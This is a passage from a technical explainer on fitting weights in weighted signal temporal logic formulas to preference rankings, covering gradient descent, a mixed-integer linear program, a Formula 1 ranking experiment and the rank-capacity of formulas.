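so its derivative is −1 with respect to w₁ and +1 with respect to w₂. Small changes in A's distance term or B's speed term have no effect on d. In the full formula with 102 weights, only four get a gradient from this pair: the two weights of the "and", the time weight at A's fastest step and the time weight at B's closest step.

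The derivative of the logistic term with respect to d is −M·p·(1 − p), where p is the pair's contribution to the loss. Karagulle and colleagues say only that M is large. If M = 100, the exponent is 100 × (−0.5 − 0.01) = −51, so p is 1 to about 22 decimal places and the derivative is about −7 × 10⁻²¹. By the chain rule, the gradient is +7 × 10⁻²¹ for w₁ and −7 × 10⁻²¹ for w₂. Gradient descent would correctly lower w₁ and raise w₂, but the gradient is practically zero.

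Adam does not solve this, because the small constant it adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, usually 10⁻⁸, is far larger than this gradient. The penalty's gradient is about 0.02 for w₁ and 0.01 for w₂ at the start, so it completely outweighs the preference's gradient, and Adam lowers both weights by about 10⁻⁵ per step. The difference d stays at −0.5 while the ratio w₂/w₁ falls, so the fit slowly moves away from the answer. A single step changes the loss by about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so if the program applies the stopping rule from one step to the next, it stops immediately.

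The table shows how the size of the derivative with respect to d depends on w₂ when w₁ = 1:

| w₂ | d | M = 100 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 2.3 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 |

With M = 100, a pair in the wrong order can outweigh the penalty only if its scores are within about 0.08 of each other, so the pairs furthest from the right order have the least influence on the fit. This also weakens one of the reasons for the 5% rule, because the logistic function matches the count best at starting points with well-separated scores, but its derivative is closest to zero there. Karagulle and colleagues tried starting gradient descent from the best random draws and found no significant improvement.

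With M = 10, the pair can move the weights even from w₂ = 0.5, but the loss matches the count less well. Three pairs that are each in the right order by 0.05 contribute 0.40 each, or 1.20 in total. If one of them were badly wrong and the other two clearly right, the total would be about 1.00. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor weights that get two pairs right over weights that get all three right. With M = 100, the three pairs that are right by 0.05 contribute only about 0.05 in total, so getting all three right gives the lower loss. A reasonable compromise is to start with a small M and raise it during the run.

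The learning rate also makes the method slow. To get from (1, 0.5) to equal weights, each weight has to move by 0.25, which takes about 25,000 steps of 10⁻⁵ even if every step is in the right direction. With 35 pairs in batches of five, one of the eleven starts would need more than 3,500 passes through the data. For the stop sign, gradient descent matched people's choices on the training pairs about as well as random sampling did, but was much slower. For the pedestrian crossing, gradient descent was too slow to converge, and Karagulle and colleagues left it out.

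### Smoothness and soundness

Karagulle and colleagues list a smaller β as another possible remedy for poor convergence, but note that it may compromise soundness. A smaller β lets more terms receive a gradient. With β = 1, A's distance term at weights (1, 0.5) would get 18% of the log-sum-exp gradient instead of none. But the logistic function's derivative would still be tiny, around 10⁻¹⁶ with M = 100, because the softened difference between A and B is about −0.39.

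Over a long drive, a small β spreads the gradient across too many steps. Suppose the closest of 50 steps has a weighted margin 1 lower than the others. That step gets only 5% of the log-sum-exp gradient with β = 1, but more than 99% with β = 10.

Approximation error causes the loss of soundness. A log-sum-exp maximum is always at least as large as the true maximum. If "eventually" covers 50 steps and each violates the requirement by 0.1, then with β = 10 the softened score is −0.1 + log(50)/10, or about +0.29. Similarly, the weighted mean can exceed the true minimum. For an "and" with margins of −0.1 and 1, it gives about +0.17 with β = 1. In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) planned a path for a simulated wheeled robot that had to stay out of a forbidden disk until it had reached another region. When they imposed this rule through a log-sum-exp score, the optimizer returned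 a path that cut 0.058 m into the disk, although the softened constraints held.

The consequences are less serious for fitting weights than for planning. After the fit, a program can discard the soft operations and rank new trajectories with the exact formula, which is sound for any positive weights. The soundness guarantee is at risk only if a controller keeps using the softened score. Softening can still reduce agreement with the preferences. With β = 1 and weights (1, 1.6), the log-sum-exp scores put A above B and E above F, but the exact scores of E and F are 1.5 and 1.6, so the second pair is in the wrong order.

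### Newer differentiable scores

Work since 2025 has made such scores faster and more accurate, mostly for planning trajectories. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaced the step-by-step calculation in Leung and colleagues' software with one that handles all time steps at once. On a graphics processor, this cut computation time by roughly 95% in one software library and 85% in another. That could help with the pedestrian formula, which has an "until" inside an "always", although the memory needed for "until" grows with the cube of the signal length.

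Kapoor and colleagues also found an error in the step-by-step approach. It applies the weighted-mean minimum repeatedly, so the values that enter first get softened more often and their gradients become too small. Log-sum-exp avoids this problem because applying it repeatedly gives the same result as applying it once to all the values. They say it is common practice in deep learning to increase β during a run so that the early steps are smooth and the later ones accurate.

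Faster evaluation helps random sampling too. On a laptop, Kapoor and colleagues' software evaluated a simple "always" formula on a 20-step signal for 90,000 different time windows in parallel, in about two milliseconds. Weight valuations should be just as easy to process this way. But by the calculation above, drawing a thousand times as many samples would offset only about ten more conditions.

Other researchers have tried to keep the score smooth without losing soundness. One way is to subtract the largest possible error from a log-sum-exp maximum, so that the smoothed score never exceeds the true one. Any trajectory with a positive score then satisfies the formula, but one that satisfies it narrowly may get a negative score. Damera and colleagues found that this does not solve the problem of long signals. In a simulation of a robot arm that briefly entered a forbidden zone and then waited,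 the share of the gradient on the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds.

Their own method, based on a function called sparsemax, kept that share at 1 and has an error of at most γ/2 per operation, where γ is a smoothing parameter. Terms that exceed the minimum by more than a threshold get a gradient of exactly zero. In a weight fit, terms nearly tied for the minimum would therefore share the gradient, but the weights on all other terms would get none, as with the exact minimum.

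Generalized means spread the gradient more widely. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes one such score as smooth and exact. Damera and colleagues point out that such scores preserve the sign of the robustness but not its size. In their tests, one version gave 1.69 to a path with an exact robustness of 0.3. This matters little for a constraint that only requires a positive score. But fitting to preference pairs involves comparing the sizes of two scores, so using a generalized mean would produce weights for a different ranking.

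Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid approximating the minimum and maximum. They prove that the error of a common pair of soft operations cannot be eliminated in general, and note that a very large β causes numerical instability. They replace a minimum with the requirement that every term be at least some number δ. For a maximum, they add non-negative variables λ that sum to 1 and require the λ-weighted average of the terms to be at least δ, which is possible exactly when the largest term is at least δ. These constraints are smooth, but the solver's result still depends on where it starts. In a test with 100 random starts, it found no solution from 19 of them, compared with 14 for the softened version.

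Han and colleagues use these rules to plan trajectories under a fixed formula. Fitting weights would require these rules for s⁺ and a mirrored set for s⁻, because the score of s⁻ has to stay below a limit. The weights would also be unknown, so the constraints would contain products of λ and w. Even with exact scores, the number of correctly ordered pairs would still change in jumps.

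## Fitting weights by mixed-integer linear programming

Random sampling and gradient descent can both miss the best valuation, and neither shows whether a better one exists. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can find the best solution to an MILP and prove that it is optimal. In November 2025, Karagulle and colleagues published a way to write the fitting task as an MILP, and the paper appeared at the American Control Conference in 2026.

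### Why the weights multiply

Engineers already used MILPs to plan trajectories. *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) turned a formula into linear constraints on an unknown trajectory, so that a solver could search for the trajectory with the highest robustness. Adding constant weights would keep the constraints linear, because a constant times an unknown is linear.

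When fitting weights, the trajectory is known and the weights are unknown. In φ, the speed margin at step t enters the score as

w₂ · u(t) · (10 − speed at t),

where w₂ is the speed weight in the "and" and u(t) is the time weight in the "always". The margin is a known number, but w₂ and u(t) are both unknown, and a linear constraint cannot contain their product. Each further level of operators adds another unknown factor. Karagulle and colleagues call the resulting constraints multi-linear, and describe problems that combine them with whole-number variables as a hard class to solve.

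The base weights of φ can take any positive values, so replacing each product with a single unknown, its base weight, makes the constraints linear. Karagulle and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that this fails when paths share weights, as in "always (distance ≥ 2 and speed ≤ 10)". Writing down the fixed ratio between the base weights of that formula brings the products back. Logarithms remove the products for both kinds of formula, because log(w₂ · u(t)) = log w₂ + log u(t), but negative numbers have no logarithm, and many margins are negative.

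### Structural pruning

Structural pruning removes terms whose robustness differs in sign from the whole formula's. It works on a tree that has one node for each subformula at each time step the calculation needs, with the margins at the bottom. For a given trajectory, the program computes the ordinary robustness of every node, then works down from the top, deleting every branch with the wrong sign.

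| Operator | If it is satisfied | If it is violated |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "always" | nothing to delete | delete the satisfied parts |
| "or", "eventually" | delete the violated parts | nothing to delete |

Deleting these branches never changes the score, because a negative minimum must come from a negative term and a positive maximum from a positive term. Positive weights do not change any signs, so the same branches can be deleted under every valuation.

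Karagulle and colleagues illustrate this with the requirement that a signal lie between 0 and 5 at some step from 3 to 5. The signal, starting at step 0, is 5, 6, 7, −1, 4, 2. Its robustness is −1 at step 3, 1 at step 4 and 2 at step 5. The formula is satisfied, so the negative branch for step 3 disappears, which leaves four of the six margins.

Drive C from the running example loses many more margins. It breaks the distance rule and keeps the speed rule, so φ is violated and the entire speed branch is deleted. If C is closer than 2 m for 3 of its 50 steps, the other 47 distance margins are deleted too, leaving 3 margins out of 100. The weights in the deleted branches stay in the program because other drives still use them.

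Pruning removes nothing from A and B, since they satisfy φ and φ contains only "and" and "always". It therefore doesn't shrink the problem for lawful drives under a formula like this, although Karagulle and colleagues present it as a way to do so. They don't measure the saving in their experiments. They leave out a comparison with the unpruned multi-linear program because it would take a great deal of computation to solve, and argue that their program is better by construction. The stronger reason for pruning is that it leaves margins of only one sign, which logarithms require.

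A trajectory with a score of exactly zero needs separate treatment because zero has no logarithm. No weights can change this score, so the program can decide all comparisons with that trajectory in advance.

### Scores in logarithms

Write v for the natural logarithm of a weight, so that v₁ = log w₁ and v₂ = log w₂. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the smallest of several positive numbers also has the smallest logarithm, and the minima and maxima can stay where they are. With the time weights at 1, the scores of A and B become:

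| Drive | Distance term | Speed term | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | v₁ + 0.69 | v₂ | the smaller of the two |
| B | v₁ | v₂ + 1.39 | the smaller of the two |

The constants are the logarithms of the margins 2, 1, 1 and 4. At weights (1, 0.5), v₁ is 0 and v₂ is −0.69, so A gets −0.69 and B gets 0. Exponentiating these gives scores of 0.5 and 1, as before.

For a violating trajectory, the program takes logarithms of the absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum. For example, a drive with margins of −1 and −3 has the score min(−w₁, −3w₂) = −max(w₁, 3w₂), so the logarithm of its violation is max(v₁, v₂ + 1.10). Of two violating drives, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher.

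Karagulle and colleagues also describe an equivalent version that puts a minus sign in front of these logarithms, so that a larger number is again better. This version can rank a pair wrongly when one drive satisfies the formula and the other violates it. At weights (1, 0.5), lawful A has a transformed score of −0.69. C scores −1, and the logarithm of its magnitude is 0, so its transformed score is 0. A program that compared these numbers directly would rank the violation above the lawful drive. Karagulle and colleagues prove that the transformation leaves the best valuation unchanged, but their proof concerns the minima and maxima within one trajectory's score and does not cover comparisons between scores of opposite sign. Soundness fixes the order of every such pair before the fitting starts, so the program can leave these pairs out and add the correct ones to the count at the end. In 2026,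 Karagulle and colleagues separate satisfying, violating and zero-score trajectories in this way.

A score and its negative cannot both have a logarithm, so the engineer first moves every "not" down to the predicates, where it just reverses an inequality. For example, "not always (distance ≥ 2)" becomes "eventually (distance < 2)". This does not change the number of weights. Karagulle and colleagues' logarithmic formula for "until" swaps the weights of the two operands relative to their original definition. The swap does not affect what the template can fit, but anyone interpreting the fitted weights needs to know which version the code uses.

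### The program

A solver still needs linear constraints that force a variable to equal a minimum. Karagulle and colleagues rely on standard encodings for this. In the one by Raman and colleagues, y stands for the minimum of several terms a₁, …, aₙ, and each term gets a binary variable pᵢ, which can only be 0 or 1:

- y ≤ aᵢ, for every i
- y ≥ aᵢ − M·(1 − pᵢ), for every i
- p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

M is a large constant. The first line keeps y from exceeding any term. Exactly one pᵢ equals 1, and for that term the second line becomes y ≥ aᵢ, so y must equal aᵢ. For the other terms, subtracting M leaves the second line with no effect. The solver can therefore set pᵢ to 1 only for a term that attains the minimum. For a maximum, the constraints are y ≥ aᵢ and y ≤ aᵢ + M·(1 − pᵢ).

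In the weight-fitting program, each term aᵢ is the sum of an unknown v and the logarithmic score of one branch. One more binary variable z for each preference pair records whether the order is right:

y(s⁺) − y(s⁻) ≥ ε − M·(1 − z).

If z is 1, the preferred trajectory must score higher by at least ε, a small positive number that rules out ties. If z is 0, the constraint has no effect. For two violating trajectories, s⁺ and s⁻ swap places on the left side of the constraint, because y then measures the size of the violation. The program maximizes the sum of the z's, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs.

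Take the two answers from the previous section: A is better than B, and E (margins 1.5 and 5) is better than F (margins 3 and 1). With ε = 0.01, one solution is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 1, so v₁ = −0.22 and v₂ = 0:

| Drive | Distance term | Speed term | Selected term | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0 | speed | 0 |
| B | −0.22 | 1.39 | distance | −0.22 |
| E | 0.18 | 1.61 | distance | 0.18 |
| F | 0.88 | 0 | speed | 0 |

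The differences are 0.22 for A and B and 0.18 for E and F. Both exceed 0.01, so both z's can be 1. Their sum is then 2, the maximum for two pairs. The selected terms are also the deciding terms, so the solution shows which moment and quantity set each score.

The difference between the logarithms of two scores depends only on their ratio. Requiring a difference of 0.01 means that the preferred trajectory must score about 1% higher. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by a factor of 2, while scores of 10 and 9 differ by a factor of only 1.11, although the gap between them is a hundred times larger. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant therefore doesn't affect the comparison. But ratios magnify small differences close to a violation. If the minimum allowed distance is 2 m, a drive that stays 2.02 m from the pedestrian counts as clearly different from one that stays 2.01 m away, even though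 a distance sensor may not be accurate enough to tell them apart.

The logarithms also need a lower limit, because M must be larger than any difference the weights can create, and a weight close to zero has a very large negative logarithm. If the smallest weight the program allows is 0.001, v cannot go below −6.9. Any positive lower limit on the weights can exclude a valuation that some set of answers requires, but one this low will rarely matter.

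### Size and solving time

With 50 steps, φ needs 102 binary variables for each lawful drive: 50 in each "always" and two in the "and". A ranking of 20 such drives needs 2,040, plus one for each of its 190 pairs. Adding a new drive therefore adds far more binary variables than adding a comparison between existing drives. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, as Kurtz and Lin (2022) explain in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*.

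They reduce the number of binary variables for trajectory planning. A planner only has to ensure that the robustness is at least some value, and for a minimum, the constraints y ≤ aᵢ do that without binary variables. Weight fitting can do the same for the minima of the preferred trajectory, whose score needs a guaranteed lower bound. The other trajectory's score needs an upper bound, so its minima still require binary variables. For the single answer "A is better than B", only B would need the 102 binary variables. A drive that is preferred in some comparisons but not in others still needs them.

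Kurtz and Lin also encode a choice among N alternatives with about log₂ N binary variables. The formula φ is in effect one minimum over 100 weighted margins, so seven binary variables would be enough for B. This may not make the solver faster, since Kurtz and Lin found that the standard encoding tends to do better on short trajectories.

Solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every binary variable take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on the number of correct pairs. It then sets one variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, computes a new limit for each, and drops any branch whose limit is no better than the best solution so far. When no branches are left, the best solution found is proven optimal.

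A large M makes these limits weak. At weights (1, 0.5), A's transformed score is 0.69 below B's, so the pair is in the wrong order. With M = 10, the pair constraint still allows z = 0.93, so a wrong pair counts almost as much as a right one. With hundreds of pairs, the first limit will often be close to the total and rule out very little. A smaller M makes the limits stronger. The same weights multiply both drives' margins, so A's score divided by B's lies between the smallest and largest ratios of their margins, here 1/4 and 2. An M of 1.4 is therefore enough for this pair, and it lowers the fractional z to 0.50.

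### Demonstrations

Karagulle and colleagues also propose learning from demonstrations, which are trajectories that a user gives as examples of good behaviour. Their objective is the sum of the demonstrations' weighted robustness scores. They state that taking the logarithm does not change the best valuation for any of their objectives. This is true for the number of correctly ordered pairs, once the program has set aside the pairs with opposite signs, but not for the sum of scores.

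For example, if A and E are the demonstrations and w₁ + w₂ = 1, the sum of the scores is highest at weights of about (0.77, 0.23), where A scores 0.23 and E scores 1.15. The sum of the logarithms is highest at (0.5, 0.5), where they score 0.5 and 0.75. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the scores, which favours valuations that give every demonstration a reasonably high score. That may be a sensible objective, but it gives different weights. To keep the original objective, the program would have to convert each y back with an exponential function, and it would no longer be linear.

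A more basic problem with the original objective is that raising a weight can never lower the demonstrations' scores if they satisfy the formula. The sum of scores has no maximum if the weights can be any positive numbers, because doubling the weights doubles it. If the weights must lie between 0 and 1, setting them all to 1 always gives the highest sum, so the fit would return ordinary robustness whatever the user demonstrated. The objective needs either a limit on the total weight, as in the example, or other trajectories that the demonstrations must outscore. Karagulle and colleagues' experiments use only comparisons and rankings, so they do not test this objective.

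### The Formula 1 experiment

The task in the larger of their two experiments is to learn to rank the cars in a Formula 1 race. The labels are official finishing orders, so the experiment tests the optimization on real data but contains no human preferences. A ranking of P cars gives P(P − 1)/2 pairs, and accuracy is the share of these pairs that the learned ranking puts in the same order as the official result.

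The formula joins five parts with "and":

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Progress | the completed share of the race is eventually at least 0 |
| Starting position | the car's position at the start is 20 or better |
| Gap | the lap-time difference to the car in front is always at most 30 s |
| Lap time | the corrected lap time is always at most 150 s |
| Pit stops | every pit stop takes at most 30 s |

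The gap and lap-time parts do not apply while a safety car or yellow flag slows the race. The corrected lap times exclude time in the pits and the estimated time lost to fuel weight, which is 0.033 seconds per kilogram, or 3.3 seconds for a full load of 100 kg.

The pit-stop part shows how pruning works on real data. It is an "or" that requires the time in the pits to be at most 0 seconds or at most 30 seconds. A stop of 25 seconds has margins of −25 and 5, so the program deletes the first alternative. A lap without a stop has margins of 0 and 30, and the program again deletes the first alternative. A stop of 40 seconds violates both alternatives and therefore the whole formula. The program then deletes every part that the car satisfies, so a good starting position or fast laps cannot raise the car's score under any weights.

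Karagulle and colleagues trained on the races at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race from 53 laps to 51. They ran everything twice, once without the cars that retired or did not start and once with them. The solver, Gurobi, started from the best of 10,000 random valuations and ran for up to four hours. They compared the results with those of the repeated random searches described in the previous section.

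The results, in per cent, with averages for sampling, were:

| Formula | Method | Training, without retirements | Test, without retirements | Training, with retirements | Test, with retirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | Sampling | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| All five parts | MILP | 92.9 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| No lap-time part | Sampling | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| No lap-time part | MILP | 93.9 | 81.7 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

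The program clearly fits the training races better than sampling does, but this advantage disappears on the 2025 race when retired cars are excluded. The 18 remaining cars form 153 pairs. The program's accuracy of 81.7% is consistent with 125 correct pairs, and the sampling average corresponds to about 126.

With retirements, the five-part formula scores 6.5 points higher than sampling on the test race, or about 12 of 190 pairs. This is weak evidence, because moving a single car 12 places in the predicted order changes 12 pairs. The test accuracy of the random searches also had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so many of them must have done as well as the program.

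These accuracies would be easier to judge alongside two simple comparisons. The first is how well starting order alone predicts finishing order. Karagulle and colleagues do not report this, although they name starting position as the most important part when retirements are excluded. The second is the sum of each car's raw lap times. Because the signals cover the whole race, this sum would reproduce the order of the cars that complete the distance almost exactly, apart from penalties. The formula does worse because its score comes from a single deciding term, while a race result depends on the total time.

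They also tested predictions from the early laps of the 2025 race. Without retirements, accuracy exceeded 85% after fifteen laps. That is higher than the 81.7% for the complete race, so either later laps made the prediction worse or the two calculations differed.

### Signs that the solver stopped early

Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that a solver with a time limit cannot guarantee the best solution. They do not report the gap between the solver's upper bound and the best valuation it had found after four hours, so "optimal" in the paper's title describes the method, not these results. The problem is large enough that the solver could plausibly have stopped before finishing. A car that satisfies all five parts needs at least 219 binary variables, so three races with 20 cars each need about 13,000, not counting any variables for the pairs.

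The results also suggest that the solver stopped early. If all cars satisfy the lap-time part, a large weight on it keeps it from ever setting a score. The five-part formula can then produce every ranking that the four-part formula can, so its best training accuracy should be at least as high. Yet with retirements it reached 85.3%, while the four-part formula reached 90.2%. The solver therefore missed a better valuation, unless some car broke the lap-time limit or the bounds or penalty on the weights ruled out such a solution.

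This affects how to interpret the drop to 64.7%. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the formula without the lap-time part overfits, meaning that its weights fit peculiarities of the training races that do not recur. The 25-point gap between training and test supports that. But the lap-time part may not be why the longer formula did better on the test race. Under random sampling, removing it changed no average by more than 0.1 points, so it seems to have had little influence on the scores. The longer formula may have done better partly because the solver made less progress in fitting its weights to the training data.

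### Overfitting and the weight penalty

The program can easily overfit because the formula has about 225 weights for a 53-lap race, while three fields of 20 cars provide only 60 trajectories. Since each lap has its own weight, the program can, for example, reduce the weight of lap 23 so that one driver's mistake on that lap determines their score in 2022. The same weight would give lap 23 special influence on the 2025 scores for no good reason.

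One remedy is regularization, a penalty in the objective that discourages extreme weights. Karagulle and colleagues set the regularization constant λ to 0.2 and suggest using a larger value or a more representative formula to reduce overfitting. They do not explain in the paper whether the penalty applies to the weights or to their logarithms, but they refer readers to their code, human2wstl, for implementation details.

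Penalizing the size of the weights does little to prevent overfitting, because the program can shrink all the weights of the outermost operator together, which lowers the penalty and keeps the overfitted order. Such a penalty is also nonlinear in v. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights' logarithms fits into a MILP and pulls every weight towards 1, and so the whole score towards ordinary robustness. With λ = 0.2, reducing one weight from 1 to 0.1 would lower the objective by 0.46, almost half as much as getting a pair wrong. The program would then lower the weight of lap 23 only if this corrected at least one pair. The program must subtract either penalty from its objective, because it maximizes that objective and would otherwise favor extreme weights.

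Reducing the number of free weights is more direct. An engineer could give all laps in a block of ten the same weight, which only requires constraints on the log weights such as v₁₁ = v₁₂. This would reduce the number of free weights in a 53-lap "always" from 53 to six, and no single lap could have its own weight.

The engineer can choose λ or the block size without using the test race by fitting on two of the three training races, measuring accuracy on the third, and repeating this with each race held out in turn. All the pairs from one race have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the weights could be fitted to a driver's bad lap, and other pairs containing that lap could inflate the measured accuracy.

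## Finding out why some pairs stay in the wrong order

After a fit, some pairs usually remain in the wrong order. The person may have answered inconsistently, the search may have missed better weights, or the formula may not be able to produce the person's ranking with any weights. An engineer who confuses these causes can run the search for hours looking for weights that don't exist, or rewrite a good formula because of one careless answer.

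### Checking the answers and the search

Some pairs can be shown to stay in the wrong order without searching over weights. If the preferred trajectory breaks a rule and the other one keeps it, soundness rules out the preferred order, and two trajectories that both score zero always tie. In the Formula 1 formula, the car that starts twentieth can score at most zero. If it finishes twelfth and every other car has a positive score, its eight pairs with the cars behind it are wrong under all weights. Comparing margins can identify more such pairs. Once every "not" applies only to predicates, raising a margin never lowers the score, so a drive with margins 1 and 3 can never outscore a drive with margins 2 and 4.

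The next check is whether the answers are consistent with each other. Any score puts trajectories in a single order, so if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every scoring method gets at least one answer wrong. Repeated questions show inconsistency more directly. In their stop-sign study, Karagulle and colleagues asked participants the same fifty questions twice. If a participant changed ten answers the second time, no formula could match more than 90 of that person's 100 answers. Repetition was probably the only possible check in that study, because with a hundred trajectories in fifty pairs, each trajectory may have appeared in only one pair, and then the answers could not form a cycle.

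One can check whether the search stopped early using the upper limit on correct pairs that a MILP solver computes. Gurobi's *MIPGap* defines the gap as the difference between the best solution found and this limit, divided by the best solution. Suppose the solver has 45 of 50 pairs right and its limit is 48.6, a gap of 8%. No weights that the program allows can get more than 48 pairs right, so at least two of the five errors are unavoidable. The other three may remain because the search stopped early, or they may also be unavoidable. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that a solver can find the best solution early and spend the rest of its time lowering the limit. Once the limit falls below 46, the 45 correct pairs are the maximum. This reasoning requires an objective that only counts correct pairs, without a penalty on the weights.

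If the search is complete and the answers contain no cycle, the remaining errors come from answers that no weights in this formula can satisfy together. In the running example, with the time weights at 1, suppose a passenger prefers B to A and F to E. The first answer requires w₂/w₁ to be below 1, and the second requires it to be above 1.5. Either answer can be satisfied alone, but not both, even though they have no drive in common.

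In a larger set of answers, a solver can locate such clashes. The engineer sets z = 1 for every pair, which requires all the answers to hold at once and makes the problem unsolvable. Gurobi can then compute an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, a set of constraints that has no solution but becomes solvable if any one constraint is dropped. The engineer can then repeat the questions that produced these constraints. There may be several such sets, and the solver doesn't necessarily return the smallest. If the passenger gives the same answers again, the formula is the more likely cause of the clash.

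In the Formula 1 experiment, either the solver or the formula causes the misordered training pairs. Inconsistent answers cannot be the cause, because the official result of a race contains no cycles. Knowing the solver's limit would help to tell which one is responsible, but Karagulle and colleagues don't report it.

### Which rankings a formula can produce

Karagulle and colleagues studied the formula's limits in a later paper, *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. They call a formula rank-realizable over a set of d trajectories if each of the d! rankings without ties results from some choice of positive weights. The formula's rank-capacity is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable. They compare this with the VC dimension in machine learning, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, but note that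 results about one do not carry over to the other.

A formula with a capacity of 45 can still be unable to reverse the order of two particular trajectories, because capacity requires only that one suitable set of 45 trajectories exists. If a set contains both lawful and violating trajectories, the weights can at best produce every order within each group.

Their first example has the score min(w₁x, w₂y), which is also the score of φ when the time weights are 1 and x and y are the distance and speed margins. The four trajectories have x = 8, 2, 1/2 and 1/8, and in each case y = 1/x. Logarithms to base 2 make the possible rankings easy to see. Write p for log₂ x, so that the trajectories lie on a line at p = 3, 1, −1 and −3. Since log₂ y = −p,

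log₂ score = min(log₂ w₁ + p, log₂ w₂ − p) = constant − |p − c|, where c = ½·log₂(w₂/w₁).

The constant is the same for all four trajectories, so the one closest to c ranks first and the one furthest away ranks last. Changing the weights moves c along the line, and two trajectories trade places when c passes the midpoint between them. The six pairs have midpoints at 2, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2, which gives these rankings:

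| Position of c | w₂/w₁ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| −1 to 0 | 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| −2 to −1 | 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| below −2 | below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The table shows that only six of the 24 rankings are reachable. Karagulle and colleagues' list of seven includes two unreachable ones, (3, 2, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1), and omits a reachable one, (3, 2, 4, 1).

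Four points on a line usually give seven rankings. In psychology, the unfolding model assumes that each person has an ideal point on a scale and prefers the objects closest to it. *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* (Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues, 2004) gives the number of possible rankings of m objects as m(m − 1)/2 + 1 if all the midpoints differ. Here, the midpoint of trajectories 1 and 4 coincides with that of 2 and 3, so both pairs switch order together, which leaves one fewer ranking. Changing x from 8 to 16 for the first trajectory, with y = 1/16, would separate the midpoints and give seven rankings.

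The limit does not depend on choosing y = 1/x. As w₂/w₁ rises, two trajectories with this score can swap order at most once, so d trajectories have at most d(d − 1)/2 + 1 reachable rankings. Three trajectories can reach at most four of their six possible rankings, so the capacity of φ with fixed time weights is 2. Ten trajectories can reach at most 46 of about 3.6 million.

### Repeating a subformula

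The formula "φ or φ" accepts exactly the same trajectories as φ, but each copy has its own weights. Karagulle and colleagues show that it can produce all 24 rankings of the four trajectories. Give the first copy weights of 8 on x and 1/2 on y, and the second copy weights of 1/2 on x and 8 on y:

| Trajectory | 8x, copy 1 | y/2, copy 1 | x/2, copy 2 | 8y, copy 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
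| 1 | 64 | 1/16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 64 | 1 |

Each copy takes the smaller of its two terms, and "or" takes the larger of the two results. All four trajectories score 1, and each gets this score from a different term. Now multiply the four weights by separate factors between 1/4 and 1. Each trajectory's score becomes the factor on its own deciding term, so choosing the order of the factors chooses the ranking. With factors of 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, in the order of the columns, trajectories 1 to 4 score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. This is the ranking 1, 3, 2, 4, which φ cannot produce. (Karagulle and colleagues allow factors down to 1/8, but below 1/4 another term can become the deciding one and change the ranking.)

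On the line of logarithms, each copy has its own ideal point, and a trajectory gets the higher of its two ratings. This also resolves the clash in the running example. With weights (3, 0.55) on one copy of φ and (1, 4) on the other, B scores 2.2 and A scores 2, while F scores 3 and E scores 2.75, so both pairs are now in the order the passenger chose.

Joining the copies with "and" does not help, because the score is then the minimum of two multiples of x and two multiples of y, and only the smaller multiple of each can affect the result. So "φ and φ" has six weights but behaves like φ, which has two. For a plain "or" of two predicates, such as "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", a second copy can add rankings only if it is joined by "and".

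### A certificate for all rankings

Checking every ranking separately quickly becomes impractical as the number of trajectories grows. Twelve trajectories can be ranked in 479,001,600 ways, and fitting weights to each ranking would take about 15 years at one second per fit. Karagulle and colleagues instead look for a single weight valuation from which every ranking can be reached, like the one in the table above.

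They define it using base weights, the products of the weights along each path, and a formal version of the deciding term. Its margin multiplied by its base weight must equal the whole formula's score and also the score of every subformula along the path, with each subformula's score multiplied by the weights above it. Repeated subformulas count separately, so "φ or φ" has twice as many terms as φ. The valuation must meet these conditions:

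- Every trajectory scores 1.
- Every trajectory has exactly one deciding term, without ties.
- No two trajectories have the same deciding term.
- The base weights are products of weights that the formula actually has.

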